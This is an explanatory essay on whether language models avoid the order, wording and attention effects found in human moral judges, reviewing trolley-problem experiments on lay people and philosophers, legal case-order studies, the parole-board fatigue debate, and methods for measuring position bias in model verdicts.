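# Whether language models escape the order effects and attention limits of human moral judges

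## What are order effects and attention limits in a moral judge?

An order effect in moral judgment is a change in a verdict caused by the order in which a judge encounters the cases or questions. Researchers often study it with the trolley problem, a set of invented emergencies in which five people will die unless someone causes the death of one. Suppose Anna reads two such cases. In the first, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In the second, a bystander saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Ben reads the same texts with the pushing case first. Anna calls the diversion permissible and Ben calls it wrong. This is little evidence of an order effect, because two people can disagree for many reasons. But if a thousand people read the cases in Anna's order and a thousand in Ben's, with each person assigned by coin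 toss, a wide gap between the groups' verdicts on the diversion has to come from the order.

This gap is troubling because what a reader read a minute earlier changes nothing about the boxcar, the switch or the six people. If the diversion is wrong, it is wrong in both orders, so many people in one of the groups have made a mistake that they cannot detect by introspection. Professional philosophers show order effects too, so training in ethics does not obviously prevent them.

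Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, seem more promising than people as moral judges. A model does not tire, can judge each case without any memory of the previous one, and could in principle work through far more cases than any person. But its verdicts may depend on details of presentation that a human reader would hardly notice. To compare the two kinds of judge, we need to know what philosophers want case verdicts for and which distortions could make them unfit for that purpose.

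### The trolley cases and the Doctrine of Double Effect

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, names three versions of the trolley problem that recur in the experiments. In Switch, someone flips a switch to divert a boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. That death doesn't help save the five, who would also have survived if the sidetrack had been empty.

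In Push, someone shoves a hiker wearing a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. The rescue works only because the hiker's body stops the boxcar.

Drop has the same structure as Push, but without the shove. Someone pulls a lever that opens a trap door, and one person falls into the boxcar's path. Comparing the two cases therefore isolates the effect of physical contact with the victim.

According to the Doctrine of Double Effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, but wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stresses that the good must still be in proportion to the harm. The doctrine separates Switch from Push but treats Push and Drop alike, since both use a person as the means of stopping the boxcar. Some philosophers doubt that it explains the trolley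 verdicts at all.

Someone who condemns Push and accepts Switch has a reason to look for a principle of this kind, while someone who judges the two cases alike has a reason to reject it. The order in which people see the cases could therefore also affect whether they accept the principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for this by asking about the doctrine only after respondents had judged the cases.

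### Why moral philosophy needs case verdicts

The philosopher John Rawls called the movement from cases to principles and back "reflective equilibrium". A person using this method starts with the moral judgments they already hold and looks for principles that would accommodate and explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, and they continue until the two agree. Someone who believes that one should always save the greater number, but recoils from Push, must qualify the belief or accept the push. In the "wide" form of the method, which Rawls favoured, they also weigh rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, including psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as dominant in moral and political philosophy.

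Any verdict can be revised in this process, but verdicts still provide much of the evidence for or against a principle. An elegant principle will not persuade someone if it conflicts with all their considered judgments about particular cases. If the verdicts are distorted, the process may therefore end with principles that fit the errors.

Rawls tried to screen out unreliable moral judgments by admitting only "considered judgments", which people make under "conditions favorable to the exercise of the sense of justice". Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, list his requirements for the person judging: a wish to reach the correct answer, a calm and clear head, nothing to gain or lose by the verdict, and some confidence in it or the ability to hold it constant for a time. A frightened judge fails these conditions, and an exhausted one probably does. A judge who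 meets them can still show an order effect, because even a calm, disinterested and confident reader has to read one case before the other.

Rawls's earlier essay, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, published in 1951, set a bar that would catch it. There he required verdicts to be stable: if competent judges decide similar cases one way one day and another way the next, none of those verdicts counts. (He also excluded hypothetical cases and preferred ones that are not especially difficult, which would have disposed of the trolley problem altogether.)

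Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the filter because they think it throws away judgments that may turn out to be valuable, and the process of adjustment can deal with the distorted ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reply to the worry about order and wording: psychology belongs among the background theories, so a person who knows about these effects can compensate for them. This is partly right, but to compensate, people must know which way the order shifted their judgments and by how much. Someone who has met the cases in only one order can't learn this by introspection and needs an experiment.

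### Four distortions that are easy to confuse

Philosophers often use "framing effect" for any influence of presentation. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) applies the term both to the wording of a scenario and to the order of several scenarios. The term is too broad for comparing people with machines, because wording effects and order effects have different remedies.

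The order of cases matters when there is carryover, that is, when an earlier case, or the judge's own answer to it, influences the verdict on a later one. Carryover can be reasonable. A reader of Push may notice a feature that Switch shares and change her mind about Switch for a good reason. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that the usual inference from order effects to unreliable intuitions rests on an ambiguous principle, and that any plausible reading of this principle leads to an untenable conclusion.

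The order of answer options can distort a verdict even on a single case. If a question offers "permissible" and "wrong", a judge with position bias leans toward whichever comes first, which can't be explained as learning from an earlier case. This bias is hard to isolate. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that an answer to a yes/no question combines a verdict, a word and a place on the page, and a change in the answer may come from any of them. Huang therefore varies them independently, for instance by asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", each with "yes" printed first and then with "no" printed first.

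A judge with limited attention may miss a fact because of where it appears in a long text. Suppose one sentence in a sixty-page hospital file records that the patient refused the operation. A judge who would give that refusal great weight on page one may overlook it on page thirty and decide the case without it, even if the judge's values are sound. Human attention may also flag with tiredness, and some researchers suspect that making many decisions in a row itself changes judgment, which they call decision fatigue. The counterpart in language models is long-context degradation, a loss of accuracy as the text a model must use grows longer.

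A change in wording can change a verdict even when the facts, their order and the answer options stay the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by the number who will die, so "200 saved" becomes 600 deaths. A preference that depends on which version one reads is a framing effect in the narrow sense. With language models, the concern extends to changes that barely count as wording, such as a different layout, and is usually called prompt sensitivity.

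Starting a new conversation prevents earlier cases from influencing a model's judgment, but the order of the answer options can still influence it. Shuffling those options doesn't keep the model from overlooking a relevant sentence on page thirty of a long document.

### The irrelevant-change test

Researchers can detect all four with one kind of experiment, in which they change a morally irrelevant detail, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. Demaree-Cotton calls a belief "determined by a frame" if the person would have formed an inconsistent belief had only the frame been different. Her argument that this is an error doesn't require anyone to know the moral truth. Someone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to the same verdict when a narrator with a Scottish accent describes the scene, because the accent is morally irrelevant. If the accent would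 have reversed the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be false.

Demaree-Cotton imagines an experiment in which 90% of people call an act right under one frame and 20% under another. She infers that a person picked at random has a 70% chance of holding a verdict that the frame determined. But 70% is the minimum, because some people may change their verdicts in the opposite direction, and those changes cancel out in the group totals. With these percentages, the true share could be as high as 90%. Experimenters usually have to rely on group totals because a person's answer under one frame can affect their answer under the other. With a model, they can present the two versions separately and measure the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change.

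A small flip rate need not discredit a judge, since few philosophers require any belief to be perfectly reliable. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief loses its justification once it is reasonable to put the chance of error as high as 0.45. Demaree-Cotton, who examines his sceptical argument, replies that we have to measure the probability of error and cannot infer it from the existence of an effect alone.

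McDonald (2021) explains that psychology can show that a process is unreliable when judgments shift with factors that both sides agree are morally irrelevant, but it cannot show that a moral belief is justified. A judge who gives the same wrong answer under every wording would pass a test for such shifts. The test also depends on both sides agreeing about what is irrelevant, which is easy for the position of an answer option but harder for a rewording that may hint at a new fact.

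### How a language model produces a verdict

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trained further, partly on human rankings of answers, to act as an assistant. Given a moral case, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program samples one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a verdict such as "wrong" is sampled from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At low temperatures the program nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher ones it picks less probable tokens more often. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even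 at temperature zero.

The context is all the text the model has before it, including instructions, the case, earlier turns of the conversation and any part of the answer already written. Separate calls to a model share no memory. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describe the companies' interfaces as stateless. The sender normally supplies the whole conversation again with every request, so a chatbot that appears to remember the previous question has received the transcript again. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation briefly between requests, but the earlier turns still form part of the context.

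Experimenters can choose which earlier cases a model has access to when it judges a new one, a control they will never have over Ben. They can present Push after Switch in one conversation and measure the carryover, or they can present Push in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier cases. They can even insert an earlier verdict that the model never gave, because Anthropic's interface accepts invented turns. But a fresh context does not reset the model itself, so if training has left a tendency to favor the first option, that tendency will be present in every call.

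Many recent models also have a reasoning setting, which Anthropic calls "thinking". The model generates working text before it answers, in which it may break the problem down or try several approaches. This text joins the context, so the verdict depends on it as well as on the case. The setting adds computation but no new facts. Anthropic's separate "effort" parameter controls how many tokens the model uses. On Claude Fable 5.2, thinking is always on, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting. An experimenter therefore cannot compare that model with and without thinking or reduce its randomness. They have to repeat each question to measure how much the answers vary.

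### Telling a pull from chance

Two calls with identical text can return different verdicts, and people waver on hard cases too. Random variation of this sort has no direction. A systematic pull does, and Huang separates the two with a pair of forms that differ in one feature, say which course of action comes first on the page. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a given course when that course comes first, and p₋ the probability when it comes second. Then

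z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The number z estimates the model's stance on a scale from −1 to +1, and b measures the effect of position on its answers. Each is calculated so that the quantity the other measures cancels out. Two hypothetical models show why both numbers are needed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the course when it comes first | 55% | 80% |
| Endorses the course when it comes second | 55% | 30% |
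| Stance (z) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pull of position (b) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Answers differ when the same form is repeated | 49.5% | 37% |
| Answers differ when the order is swapped | 49.5% | 62% |

Model A has no position bias, yet its verdict changes in almost half of the swapped pairs. A researcher who reported only that flip rate would mistake chance for bias. The flip rate has to be compared with how often the verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated, and this comparison reveals Model B's position bias. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove B's bias. Counterbalancing, which presents both orders equally often, cancels the bias in the average and brings B to the same 55% as A, though any single verdict from B still depends on the order of the options.

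The strength of the judge's leaning matters as well. Huang models the two probabilities as

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's stance as measured separately on rating scales, m is the size of the pull, and s describes how gradually the model passes from one verdict to the other. Set both m and s to 0.2. On a perfectly balanced case (θ = 0), changing the order takes the probability of endorsement from 73% to 27%. On a clear case (θ = 0.8) the same pull takes it only from 99% to 95%. A judge that has faced nothing but clear cases can therefore look immune to a distortion that would decide its verdict on a near-tie case.

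## How far does the order of cases move human verdicts, including philosophers'?

In 1996 the psychologists Petrinovich and O'Neill gave people short series of life-and-death dilemmas, in one order or its reverse. One series began with Switch, followed by two medical cases in which the only way to save five dying people is to kill a healthy one. Respondents rated their agreement with acting on a scale from −5 to +5. Switch averaged 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it came last, while ratings of the medical cases were about the same in both orders. The original analysis tested the whole series at once and found no significant effect for this series. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) found the shift in Switch when they reanalyzed the data in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, comparing the two orders one case at a time.

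The same lopsided pattern appears elsewhere. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people called diverting the trolley acceptable if they judged it first, but only 78% did if they had just judged a case of pushing a stranger off a footbridge. Acceptance of the push stayed between 46% and 48%. The philosopher Norcross had noticed a similar effect among his students. Most permit the diversion, but considerably fewer do after hearing about a surgeon who could kill one healthy person for their organs.

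### When the majority changes sides

Most people in Lanteri's experiment accepted the diversion in both orders. Wiegmann and colleagues wanted to know whether order could reverse the majority's verdict. They suspected that people carry a verdict over more easily between similar cases, so they placed three intermediate cases between Push and Switch, each only slightly different from the next. Fifty people in Göttingen judged all five cases, half starting from Push and half from Switch. They rated whether the agent in each case should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). Another 100 students had judged one case each, and their ratings served as a baseline.

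| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Drop | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who saw Switch first gave each case roughly the rating it gets on its own, while people who saw Push first rated every later case almost as low as Push. When Switch came first, 17 of 25 people approved of it; when it came after Push, 17 of 25 rejected it. Disapproval was also less likely to change than approval. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only 3 had changed to approval by the end, whereas 11 of the 17 who began by approving of Switch had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

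The shift seems to depend on how much more acceptable a case normally is than the one before it. These figures don't fit well with the idea that order matters most for near-tie cases, because Drop on its own was rated almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, yet it moved less than Switch, the case people liked best. With 25 people in each order, the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain. Wiegmann and colleagues also didn't compare a gradual series with an abrupt one, so the role of similarity remains a conjecture.

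### Why does Push change Switch so much more than Switch changes Push?

One explanation is that the emotional aversion people feel to Push lingers and affects their verdict on Switch a minute later. On this view, people who see Switch first begin by weighing five lives against one, but this doesn't reduce their aversion to Push when they read it. In brain-imaging studies by Joshua Greene and his collaborators, cases like Push activated regions associated with emotional processing more than cases like Switch did.

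In 2014 Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed a different account, in which people carry over a way of reading the causal structure from one case to the next. Push has a single causal chain, from the shove to the hiker's death to the rescue. In Switch the lever has two separate effects, saving the five and killing the one. Readers of Switch normally attend to the path from the lever to the rescue. But people who have just read Push have been attending to a path from an action to a death, and Switch contains such a path too, so the killing stands out to them. The transfer fails in the other direction because Push has no path to the rescue that bypasses the death.

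The two accounts make different predictions about a case in which someone pushes five people off the track to save them, and the train then kills another person further along. Like Push, this case involves physical force. If lingering emotion caused order effects, judging one case first should affect the verdict on the other, but Wiegmann and Waldmann found no order effect between them. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, thought this single example was not enough to settle the matter and looked for order effects in cases that arouse little emotion.

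Mihailov and colleagues began by replicating the usual asymmetry with Push and Switch. When they replaced Push with Drop, which removes the shove, order still affected the gap between the two verdicts, but neither verdict on its own moved significantly. They count this against the emotion account, though the evidence is weak and dropping someone through a trap door is still an emotional case. They then tested two less emotional cases. In one, a toy train is about to smash five teacups, and someone can divert it toward one cup. In the other, a toy truck threatens five cups, and someone can stop it by throwing another cup at it. Asked whether one cup should be broken to save five, people rated the diversion lower after the throw, and they also rated the throw higher after the diversion. So order effects can occur with almost no emotion at stake. But the causal account predicted an effect in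 only one direction, and Mihailov and colleagues say they can't yet explain the symmetrical one.

Wiegmann and colleagues had earlier suggested another mechanism, in which people feel a need to justify prohibiting an act but seldom permitting one. A reader who condemns Push may therefore formulate a reason, such as that one must not kill an innocent person, and then find that it condemns Switch as well. A reader who starts by permitting Switch has no such reason to apply to Push. Carryover would then come from reasoning, possibly together with emotion. No experiment has yet isolated this mechanism.

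### What Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers

The order of the trolley cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even though many philosophers have taught the cases for years and could simply report the view they already hold. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with other academics and with non-academics by recording how often respondents gave both cases in a pair the same rating. Among philosophers, 54% rated the trolley cases alike when Switch came first and 73% when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics. For philosophers with a doctorate and a competence in ethics, they were 50% and 75%.

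Order also affected verdicts outside trolley cases. Demaree-Cotton tabulates the results for a pair of cases about a drowning man, in which someone either snatches his life vest or fails to offer him one. Order changed the share of philosophers who thought the two equally bad by 13 percentage points, compared with 19 for other academics and 11 for non-academics. Order had less effect on cases of moral luck, in which the same careless act may or may not happen to cause harm.

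Respondents then said whether they accepted the Doctrine of Double Effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. This is more alarming than the shift in verdicts, because people who use reflective equilibrium rely on conflicts between their verdicts and principles to reveal mistakes. No conflict appears if the order of the cases shifts both in the same direction.

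Three years later Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch together with either Push or Drop, on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). Half received instructions to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and think about how they would respond to variants of the case. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. A philosopher who reads about one runaway boxcar can guess which case is coming next, so the instructions and the wait gave experts a good chance to avoid the order effect.

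Across all respondents, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). Ratings of the other cases moved toward those of Switch, but less. Push went from 5.5 to 5.2 (d = 0.18) and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3 (d = 0.31). The sample was large enough to show that ratings of Push can shift too. The result for Drop is also hard for the causal account to explain, because Drop has the same single causal chain as Push, so attention to the rescue in Switch should not have changed how people judged it.

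Ratings can drift just because people use their first answer to calibrate the scale. The share of people who rated both cases the same is less open to this objection. It also bears more directly on the Doctrine of Double Effect, under which the cases differ.

| Rated the two cases alike | Switch first | Push or Drop first |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All respondents, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
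| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, both pairs combined | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, both pairs combined | 42% | 52% |

The last two rows don't establish that specializing in ethics makes a person more suggestible, because the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance, only 99 specialists contributed to it, and it was one of many comparisons. But the results don't support the idea that specialists are protected either. The study had a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small difference between philosophers and other academics in the size of the order effect, and it detected none.

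Reflection changed people's verdicts but left the order effect just as large. Those in the reflection group took about twice as long, and 39% of them rated the two cases alike, compared with 54% of the others. Familiarity with the cases and self-declared expertise made no difference to the order effect either. Two-fifths of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment, but their verdicts moved about as much as everyone else's, so they apparently could not tell by introspection which of their opinions were stable.

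Wording had an even larger effect than order. In scenarios that describe the same outcomes as either lives saved or deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when they first saw the options described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they first saw them described in terms of lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Over 60% of the philosophers said they were familiar with this kind of effect.

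The finding about the Doctrine of Double Effect did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first, a small difference in the opposite direction. The design had changed in several ways, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few for a fair comparison. Still, the evidence that order affects the principles philosophers endorse, as well as their verdicts, is now mixed. The case they had just read, if not the order of cases, did influence their view of a general principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when the harm is personal and face to face. Among philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% called the personal way morally better, against 22% of those who had judged Push.

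### The expertise defence

Many philosophers had answered the early experiments on ordinary people with the expertise defence, which holds that only trained judgment counts, just as nobody tests mathematics by polling the public. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) argue in *Moral Intuitions* that this defence requires philosophers' verdicts to differ from other people's and to be less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

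Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite some evidence that philosophers reason unusually well. Philosophers outperform others on short mathematical problems with a tempting wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers do. But these skills may not carry over to verdicts about cases. In another study they cite, intelligence analysts, whose job is to weigh evidence, were more prone than college students to the save/die effect. A plausible reason is that philosophers get no feedback when they misjudge a case such as Switch, whereas chess players who misjudge a position lose the game. Horvath and Wiegmann (2016), in *Intuitive expertise and intuitions about knowledge*, therefore prefer testing experts directly to inferring their abilities from other evidence.

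In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five distortions at once. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each with one version worded to raise agreement with a moral claim and another worded to lower it. In one scenario, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Half of the participants read that the noise would save the five, and half read that it would kill the fisherman. Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect looked somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

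Taken singly, the scenarios give the defence a little more to work with. By the strict statistical criterion, only the save/die version of the disease problem moved the philosophers, while the shark's wording also moved lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage for the philosophers, though Wiegmann later conceded that the lay result would lose significance after a correction for testing several effects. And one of the five distortions was probably not there at all. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had reported that verdicts depend on whether the agent in the story is "you" or a named stranger, but the larger study found no such effect in either group. (The scenarios always came in the same order, so none of this bears on order effects directly.)

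Verdicts on Push, the steadiest of the trolley cases, hardly respond to order, but they can shift when the story includes irrelevant options. The philosopher Peter Unger claimed that people would stop objecting to the push if the story offered extra, irrelevant options besides pushing and doing nothing. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) tested this on lay people and expert moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, and found that the extra options raised the ratings for pushing overall.

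The defence now has to be made case by case. Philosophers may resist some distortions in some kinds of case, but only experiments can show which. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would give the same verdict whatever the order of the cases. But they have not yet found a level of expertise at which the order effect fades.

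### Juries, courts and the contrast effect

In common-law countries an early decision can bind later ones, so if the order of cases influences the first verdicts, precedent may preserve that influence. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, looked for order effects in five studies with 1,023 participants, almost all of them lay people. Each participant decided two life-or-death cases, one that people tend to view favourably on its own and one that they tend to view unfavourably.

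In the first study, a hospital patient who wanted to die and donate his organs asked a court for permission to end his life there. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of participants granted the request if they decided it first, but only 39% did if they had already decided an otherwise identical request from a patient with depression. This is the familiar pattern, in which people approve less of the more acceptable case after judging the less acceptable one.

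Troop and Lagnado based the second study on an English prosecution of 1884, in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In one version, two men kill the sleeping apprentice. In the other, the whole crew draws lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. Participants rated how reasonable it was for the survivors to plead that circumstances had forced them. For the killing of the apprentice, the plea scored 51.5 out of 100 when that case came first and 36.2 when it followed the captain's. The new finding was that judgments of the harsher case shifted away from the verdict before it. Guilty verdicts in the apprentice's case also rose from 71% to 82% when it came second, although that change fell just short of significance. The verdict on the captain's case did not shift significantly.

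A wish to be consistent cannot explain this result, because it would pull the later verdict toward the earlier one. Perhaps the earlier case draws attention to a fact that people would otherwise overlook. For example, after reading about a crew that drew lots, a reader would notice that nobody asked the apprentice. This explanation fits both studies, but the effect did not reappear when Troop and Lagnado drew attention to the suspected facts in other ways.

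Contrast also appears in other legal decisions. In *It's all relative*, people playing grand jurors were more likely to send a case to trial if they had first evaluated cases with weaker evidence. Participants who had read weak parole applications also judged the next applicants to be more rehabilitated. Order effects are therefore hard to correct by thinking harder. A juror would have to know whether the earlier case had pulled her verdict toward it or pushed it away, and 61% of the participants in the lifeboat study did not believe the earlier case had influenced them at all.

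It is unknown whether experienced judges show the same effect of case order. Research on professionals mostly concerns the order of evidence within a single case. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested judges, prosecutors and attorneys on summaries of real cases. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, report that legal professionals, including judges, are susceptible to biases of that kind.

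### Do most verdicts stay the same?

Each of these shifts leaves many people's verdicts unchanged, and Demaree-Cotton uses this to defend moral intuition. She collected the published experiments on order and wording and estimated the share of people in each who would have given the same verdict under the other presentation. The average over thirty significant effects was 80%. Because this puts the chance of error well below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, she concludes that he has not shown moral intuitions to be unreliable.

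Her figures imply that intuition is even more reliable than she says. If a yes-or-no verdict depends on the order, it is still right in one of the two orders. So if 20% of verdicts depend on order and both orders are equally common, order makes about 10% of verdicts wrong. She also suspects that the experiments exaggerate the problem, because they use strange dilemmas on which people have no strong views. Research outside ethics suggests that framing effects shrink or vanish when people have firm attitudes or a personal stake. For example, what people read beforehand is unlikely to change anyone's verdict on torturing a child.

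Group totals, however, show only the minimum share of verdicts that change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore measured how the same individuals responded to different framings, and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger. People can also keep the same verdict but hold it with less confidence. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. In the method of reflective equilibrium, people decide whether to give up a principle or a verdict that conflicts with it partly by how confident they are of each.

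Distortions may also accumulate. If three irrelevant features of a case each had an independent 20% chance of deciding someone's verdict, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and replies that nobody knows whether the effects are independent. The experiments also don't show whether everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are always vulnerable.

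A more serious difficulty is that philosophers choose cases such as Switch and Push because moral principles disagree about them. The cases that matter most in moral theory are therefore likely to be less stable than the average of 80% over many kinds of moral judgment suggests. Among the ethics specialists in the 2015 study, order changed the share who treated Switch and Push alike by 30 percentage points, and whether to treat them alike is the question the Doctrine of Double Effect is about.

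### Can the first case rationally inform the second?

Some of those who changed their minds may have been right to do so. Horne and Livengood point out that in most of these experiments people answer after each case, so the second answer can reflect something they learned from the first case. They call this an "updating effect" and argue that it is no reason by itself to distrust a judgment. They reserve "genuine ordering effect" for experiments that ask only after people have seen everything, so that respondents differ only in the order in which they got the same information. A genuine ordering effect would be more worrying, but they think the evidence for it in thought experiments is weak. They add that a rule against trusting any judgment with such an effect would also count against perception, memory and testimony.

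More than three-quarters of the philosophers in the 2015 study already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect, so a minute with Push can't have taught them much. It might have given them a good reason to change their minds by reminding them of something, such as the fact that the man on the sidetrack is as innocent as the hiker. But in that case, the people who judged Switch first did so without properly considering that fact, and their more lenient verdict is the mistaken one. So we can interpret the respondents as rational only if we doubt the verdict people give when they meet Switch on its own, as most of them first do.

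The best evidence against the rational interpretation would be an effect that remains after everyone has seen both cases. The question about the Doctrine of Double Effect met this condition because respondents answered it at the end, but the 16-point gap it produced among philosophers in 2012 failed to replicate. A better test would show people both cases and then ask for both verdicts again. The order effect would look like learning if those who began with Switch now judged it as harshly as those who began with Push, but not if the gap remained.

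The save/die effect also has a rational interpretation. The psychologist Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400", which would make it sensible to prefer the safe programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have made as much difference in the second scenario as in the first. It made less, because people who had chosen under one wording leaned toward the same choice under the other. This carryover partly undid a distortion that appears in full when people judge a single case.

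## Do tired people judge moral cases differently?

The order effects in the last section mostly come from people who judged a handful of short cases, so tiredness is unlikely to explain them. Court judges decide cases for hours, and many people suspect that their rulings change during the day as they tire. If so, a language model would have an advantage over human judges because it can't tire. The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel.

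### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days. A judge heard between 14 and 35 requests a day, mostly for parole, and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions. The judges approved about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. All eight approved a larger share of requests early in a session than late. The pattern held after statistical controls for the gravity of the crime, the time served, earlier imprisonments and the prospect of a rehabilitation programme.

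Danziger and colleagues proposed that making decisions uses up mental resources, and that a depleted judge takes the easiest option, which is to leave the prisoner in prison. Rejections did seem easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written rulings were about half as long. The result became famous as the "hungry judge" effect, but when Danziger and colleagues included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This hints that deciding matters more than hunger, but the evidence is weak because the two measures rise together.

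The size of the drop made other researchers suspicious. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted a fall from 65% to 5% into a standardized difference of d = 1.96, about three times the effect of order on verdicts about Switch. Laboratory experiments on mental depletion find much smaller effects. A replication by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, measured d = 0.04. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who thought that if hunger affected people this strongly, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Glöckner concedes that a day in court may be more exhausting than a laboratory task.

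The fatigue explanation assumes that the late cases were like the early ones. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the cases differed. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. By Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's count, these prisoners made up about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the order still predicted the rulings after they controlled for legal representation but, as Chatziathanasiou points out, they did not report how much smaller the effect became.

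Still, lawyers can't account for the whole drop. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late prisoner did, those success rates would produce a drop of only 20 percentage points.

### How a tireless judge could produce the same curve

Glöckner found another explanation that doesn't involve fatigue. A judge who wants a break after about an hour might guess from the thickness of the next file how long the case will take, and save it for the start of the next session if it looks long. Approvals take longer than rejections, so the cases she postpones would disproportionately be ones she will approve. This would lower the approval rate at the end of one session and raise it at the start of the next.

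Glöckner simulated such a judge on 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of them approvals. He used the parole study's average lengths for approvals and rejections and limited each session to 60 minutes. The table shows what his assumptions imply when a judge has only a few minutes left in the session.

| Minutes left in the session | Approvals short enough to fit | Rejections short enough to fit | Approvals as a share of the cases that fit |
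|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The simulated judge decides every case on its merits, yet the approval rate falls from about 45% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end.

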